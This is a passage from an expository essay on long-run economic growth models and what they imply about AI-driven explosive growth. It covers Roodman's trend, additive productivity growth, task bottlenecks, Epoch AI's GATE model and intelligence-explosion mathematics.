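Even where both values lead to acceleration, they do so at very different speeds. Under Roodman's simplifications for converting B into φ, a φ of −3 corresponds to a B of only about 0.15. An economy growing at 3% would then be about 220 years from an explosion, compared with 60 years when B is 0.55.

Errors in both estimates probably exaggerate the gap between them. The long-run fit attributes all acceleration to the size of the economy, so if better institutions and a larger research share also raised growth, the true return to research is below 0.2. In the American data, official research spending covers only part of what people do to innovate, and some of its increase since 1930 probably came from companies setting up formal laboratories for work that engineers and mechanics were already doing.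 If so, research effort rose less than the figures show, and ideas have not become harder to find as quickly as −3 implies. Roodman suggests that ideas may have become harder to find in the last fifty years without any clear trend over the longer period.

### A shrinking population

Charles Jones's 2022 paper *The End of Economic Growth?* considers what happens to future growth if fertility stays below the level that keeps population constant, as it has for decades in many rich countries. Earlier models usually assumed that population would grow or level off, and Jones showed that a permanent decline leads to a much worse result.

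The reason follows from the equation for ideas. In the earlier example, a million researchers initially improve technology by 1% a year when θ is 2. If their number stays constant, technology doubles after 150 years and continues to rise without limit. If their number instead shrinks by 1% a year, technology approaches a ceiling 73% above its starting level, because each generation of researchers is smaller than the last and faces harder problems. Living standards level off as the population gradually disappears.

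Jones called this outcome an "Empty Planet". It can occur even if ideas do not get harder to find, because a number of researchers that shrinks toward zero can make only a limited number of discoveries. But the population decline must last indefinitely. A recovery in fertility or a temporary rise in the share of people doing research would postpone the ceiling or raise it.

The models of take-off are little help in judging how likely this is. In Jones's earlier simulation, birth and death rates approach zero as people become extremely rich, so population eventually stabilises. He chose those limits because he had no data on very rich societies. A small change in either limit would make the population grow or shrink forever, with opposite consequences for income.

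### Growth by constant amounts

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) questioned whether technology ever grew exponentially. Economists commonly use total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces with given amounts of labour and capital, as a stand-in for technology. Philippon found that it rises by roughly constant amounts each year rather than constant percentages.

Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this claim more formally. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and about 1% after sixty years. The productivity slowdown would then be ordinary additive growth that economists had mistakenly compared with an exponential curve.

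The test compares ten-year forecasts from two models. In the additive model, productivity rises each year by an amount that can drift slowly over time, and in the exponential model it rises by a percentage that can drift in the same way. Jones and colleagues gave the exponential model a 90% prior probability. Data up to 1960 barely changed this, but after about 1980 almost all the probability shifted to the additive model. The additive model's typical error was about a third smaller for the United States, and its errors were also smaller in 22 of the 23 countries in the main dataset. The evidence for China, which they examined separately, was inconclusive. The abstract of a later version emphasizes the United States and describes the international data as consistent with additive growth.

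If the pattern continues, growth rates will gradually approach zero, although living standards will still rise by a larger amount each year. Firms invest more as productivity improves, so output per hour grows about one and a half times as fast as productivity. In the American example, output per hour would grow by roughly 1.3% a year now and 0.8% a year in 2100.

A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique of the original paper. The critique found that exponential curves fit longer periods better in a fair comparison. According to the comment, the additive model's recent success also owes more to its assumptions about random errors than to its assumption about growth. Jones and colleagues later tested several assumptions about the errors and got similar results for the United States, which weakens the objection about errors. But they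 acknowledge that they can't reject models with growth between the additive and exponential patterns. One such model is semi-endogenous growth in which the number of researchers rises more and more slowly, which would also produce falling percentage growth.

Additive growth does not remove the puzzle about research either. In the equation for ideas, a constant number of researchers produces constant yearly gains if θ is 1. But the measured number of researchers has risen greatly, so constant gains mean each researcher now adds less. θ must therefore be above 1. Jones and colleagues say their model leaves this puzzle unsolved.

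Philippon found that the yearly gain in productivity changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. In the American data, the last of these changes more than tripled the gain. The model of constant yearly gains therefore fits periods of a century or more, but does not explain the upward jumps between them. The forecast that growth rates will fall towards zero assumes that there will be no more jumps.

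## What the trend can say about AI

Advanced AI is the most widely discussed possible cause of another upward jump in growth. Some people have also used the growth trend to argue that advanced AI is probably near. World output has accelerated over twelve thousand years, and the fitted trend reaches growth of 30% a year within decades. They reason that only advanced AI could plausibly make the economy grow that fast.

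### From a growth trend to a date for AI

The trend doesn't give a reliable date for 30% growth. Roodman's equation puts the median year at 2043, but only because it predicts an immediate jump in growth to 7%. When Davidson started the equation from the actual growth rate, the date moved to about 2075.

The claim that only AI could cause such growth is better supported. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that China's catch-up growth ran at about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. It also argues that, as long as people do the research, long-run growth should not be much faster than the fastest population growth, which is about 3% a year. Growth of 30% a year would need a workforce that expands far faster than the human population can.

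If 30% growth requires AI, the growth forecast is not independent evidence about AI. Someone with good reasons to think that advanced AI is a century away should conclude that the trend will not continue. The equation gives no grounds for rejecting that conclusion, because it has no term for AI.

The most serious problem is that the equation assumes that more output still leads to more people, a feedback loop that Davidson thinks broke around 1880. AI might restore the loop, but the equation contains no information about when that would happen.

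If AI restores the feedback at its historical strength (B = 0.552) while the economy is growing at 3% a year, the equation implies that, without shocks, growth would take another 54 years to reach 30% a year. That would be 2084 if the feedback restarts in 2030, or 2114 if it restarts in 2060. The equation doesn't predict the restart year, so the forecaster has to estimate it from other evidence.

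Even the 54-year figure may be very inaccurate, since AI's feedback could differ from the historical feedback in both speed and strength. A child takes about two decades to become a worker, while copying a trained AI system takes very little time once the computers exist. But chip factories and power stations still take years to build. The historical estimate of B also reflects changes such as better property rights and the spread of schooling, which have no obvious counterpart in an economy of AI workers.

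The trend still supports a weaker claim, that growth could rise sharply again. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson at Open Philanthropy, had defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to roughly 20–30% a year, and gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such a forecast, and concluded that it did not. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so the last 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase of that size. This is true even if the past increases were sudden steps, unless there is some reason no more can occur.

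### How output could buy workers

If AI systems can do the work of people, a richer economy can build more chips, run more digital workers on them, and use those workers to produce more output and better technology. Investment can then increase labour as it does capital, and this feedback loop no longer depends on how many children people have.

The effect on growth can be calculated with semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find. Suppose output and research spending both grow at 3% a year. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy, technology then improves by about 1%. If capital has an exponent of 0.3 and the human workforce is constant, output can grow by only 1% + 0.3 × 3%, or 1.9%, so growth slows. If machines can do all the work and the exponent rises to 1, output can grow by 4%, so growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu put the dividing line at an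 exponent of about 0.68.

They also show that growth could be very fast without any improvement in technology. In this second model, the economy saves a share s of its output and spends part of it on digital workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

To estimate the cost, they assumed that a digital worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, hardware that fast cost roughly $15,000, so saving 20% of output would be enough. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, however, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The figures also leave out robots. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would cut the cost to a tenth in a little over eight years.

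In this second model, the economy would switch from one steady growth rate to a much higher one, which looks more like a new growth era than a continuation of Roodman's curve.

### Weak links

The main objection is that AI may not take over every task. If production needs both automated and human work, the slowest part can hold back the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a result by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes all such "weak links". The paper argues that the last weak link will be checking AI's work, so even 1% of essential human oversight would prevent a singularity.

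Output can still grow a great deal when some tasks remain bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much it rises if automated tasks come to need almost no resources and all the remaining resources move to the other tasks. The increase depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. The next table applies their formula to an elasticity of 0.5 and to a more pessimistic one of a third. It also shows the longest the increase could take with growth still averaging 30% a year.

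| Share of tasks not automated | Rise in output, elasticity 0.5 | Longest transition | Rise in output, elasticity 1/3 | Longest transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16-fold | 11 years | 8-fold | 8 years |
| 10% | 100-fold | 18 years | 32-fold | 13 years |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 35 years | 1,000-fold | 26 years |

If 1% of tasks still need people, output could grow a thousandfold or more before it stops growing. These are upper limits, because AI labour would never be free. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. The output calculation also assumes that people can move into the remaining work. If only a few have the skills to check what AI produces, the gains would be much smaller.

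The argument therefore depends largely on how quickly the last tasks are automated. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth eventually slows if the share of research that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes infinite in finite time because data and capital keep extending the range of automated tasks, but the model assumes that all tasks enter production in the same way. None of these models can establish how fast the hardest tasks will be automated.

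Land and energy could also run short. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and cities cover only one or two per cent of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that these limits leave room for output to rise about a hundredfold even if efficiency never improves. At 30% a year, the economy would use up that room in less than 18 years, but explosive growth would already have begun by then.

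They also tried to estimate the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck from history. Growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck, population, has appeared in that time. A simple rule for rare events gives a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is lower, but a rule applied to a single event can hardly distinguish 40% from 20%. They put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%.

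Epoch AI later simulated the whole loop in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase the computing power available for AI. More computing power automates more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model includes bottlenecks between tasks and makes rapid investment costly. According to *Announcing GATE*, it still produces dramatic gains over about a decade. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI reports that the results made explosive growth seem possible in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected.

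The speed of growth in GATE depends partly on its planner, who chooses investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption and, in the basic version, knows the future. In the simulations, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion in commitments that Epoch AI gives for comparison. Actual companies do not know the returns and cannot capture all the benefits. The model also assumes that AI software can replace people in every task without robots, although it leaves out other technological progress that would make growth faster. It is more useful for showing how the parts of the loop interact than for predicting when growth will accelerate.

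### Which feedback loops reach infinity

Two papers from 2026 apply the mathematics of explosive growth to AI research. They study an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems and progress speeds up. The growing quantity in their models is AI capability or efficiency, so an explosion in it does not imply one in world output.

Ord focuses on the generation time, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. He treats capability as a single number and assumes that each trip adds a finite amount to it. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit.

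A 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, computers double in speed after two years, and the AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time if generation times shrink too slowly, however large the improvements are. Generation times shrink too slowly if the nth generation takes 1/n years. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, capability can reach infinity in a finite time even if each improvement is smaller than the last.

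Ord doubts that generation times can fall towards zero, since training a model or designing a new chip takes some minimum time. Suppose each generation improves capability by 20%, and the time per generation falls from a year to a month and stays there. Capability grows by 20% a year at first and about ninefold a year once generations take a month. Growth speeds up while the generation time is falling, then continues at a much higher constant rate until capability approaches some ceiling.

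This result also limits what anyone can infer from measurements. If monthly growth in capability rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, and kept rising by ten points a month, capability would still be finite on every date. Ord concludes that data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a path to infinity without strong assumptions about the growth equation. The same is true of world output, since the power law and a curve that stays finite can look alike for decades.

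### A random date for an intelligence explosion

Roodman's question about chance also arises for AI. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that improvements to AI arrive at random moments, and more often as capability rises. Each improvement multiplies capability by a factor above one, and these factors are independent of one another. They prove that an explosion is certain if the returns to research effort outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only when an explosion happens.

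In Roodman's model, by contrast, strong enough shocks can prevent an explosion. The models differ because his shocks include losses, such as plagues, while every random event in Li and colleagues' model is an improvement.

For illustration, they use parameter values from a working paper by Chan and colleagues, under which the quality of AI software initially doubles about every four and a half months. They then calculate how soon an ideal observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential progress with an error rate of 5%. Times in the next table are in months.

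| Size of each improvement | Average time to explosion | Middle 90% of times | Improvements needed for detection | Average time to detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the date is fairly predictable, and most of the time remains when an observer detects the acceleration. If progress comes in a few large jumps, the observer detects it only when almost no time is left. Waiting does not make the forecast more precise relative to the time remaining. With doubling-sized improvements, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always about 37% of its average, whether two years or two weeks remain.

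The ideal observer sees every improvement as it happens, and knows both the original rate of progress and what acceleration would look like. The table therefore shows the best an observer could do with a record of improvements alone. Outsiders see model releases and test scores, and do not know what counts as one improvement.

Uncertainty about the parameters matters more than random timing. Li and colleagues also use a range of parameter values based on published estimates, which gives about a 74% chance that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. If the feedback is that strong, the wait still has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. The average wait is infinite because feedback barely above the threshold takes extremely long to cause an explosion.

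They also confirm Ord's point about delay. If every improvement takes three months to reach the AI systems doing the research, capability never becomes infinite, but it still rises extraordinarily fast, with its logarithm doubling about every six months. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, so it cannot show that real AI research would follow such a path. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds these inputs to a similar feedback loop and finds that the loop could weaken in several places, for example if some research steps still need people or if there is too little computing power for experiments.

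### Rapid AI progress and 3% growth

AI has changed the work of AI companies much faster than it has changed world output. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for each workday of its research staff, according to company figures that Li and colleagues cite. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. That month, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year.

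The agents' running time is only an indirect measure of faster research. An hour of agent time can be worth more or less than an hour of a person's work, and Li and colleagues note that OpenAI also had more computing power and still relied on people to direct the work. The figure shows that AI now plays a large part in AI research, but not whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

Forecasts of growth also differ greatly. In the 2018 survey of economists, the average forecast was that income per person would grow about 2.1% a year to 2100. Only five years later, Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds of explosive growth. The survey gave respondents no information about advanced AI or any other mechanism for faster growth, so part of the gap may reflect what they had in mind. The survey is also too old to show how economists have responded to progress in AI since then.

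Rapid progress in AI and ordinary economic growth can coexist for a while because AI begins as a small part of the economy, and because some advances, such as a new proof in mathematics, add almost nothing to output until someone finds a use for them. Even when AI takes over paid work, the gains can come late because the remaining tasks limit total output. Suppose AI takes over 2% of today's tasks each year, under the same assumptions as in the table of bottlenecks and with an elasticity of 0.5. Automation adds about 4% to output in the first year. The same pace adds 23% in a year when only 20% of tasks remain, and 56% when 10% remain.

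Poor measurement probably explains little of the delay. National accounts miss much of the value of free services such as online search, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They expect statistical agencies to notice a change as large as explosive growth.

Total output would still be a late indicator of an acceleration driven by AI. Suppose AI services make up 1% of the economy and double in value every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is 4% in the first year, 5% in the second and 7% in the third, all within the world economy's range since 1950. It exceeds the postwar record only in the fourth year, at 10%, and passes 30% in the seventh.
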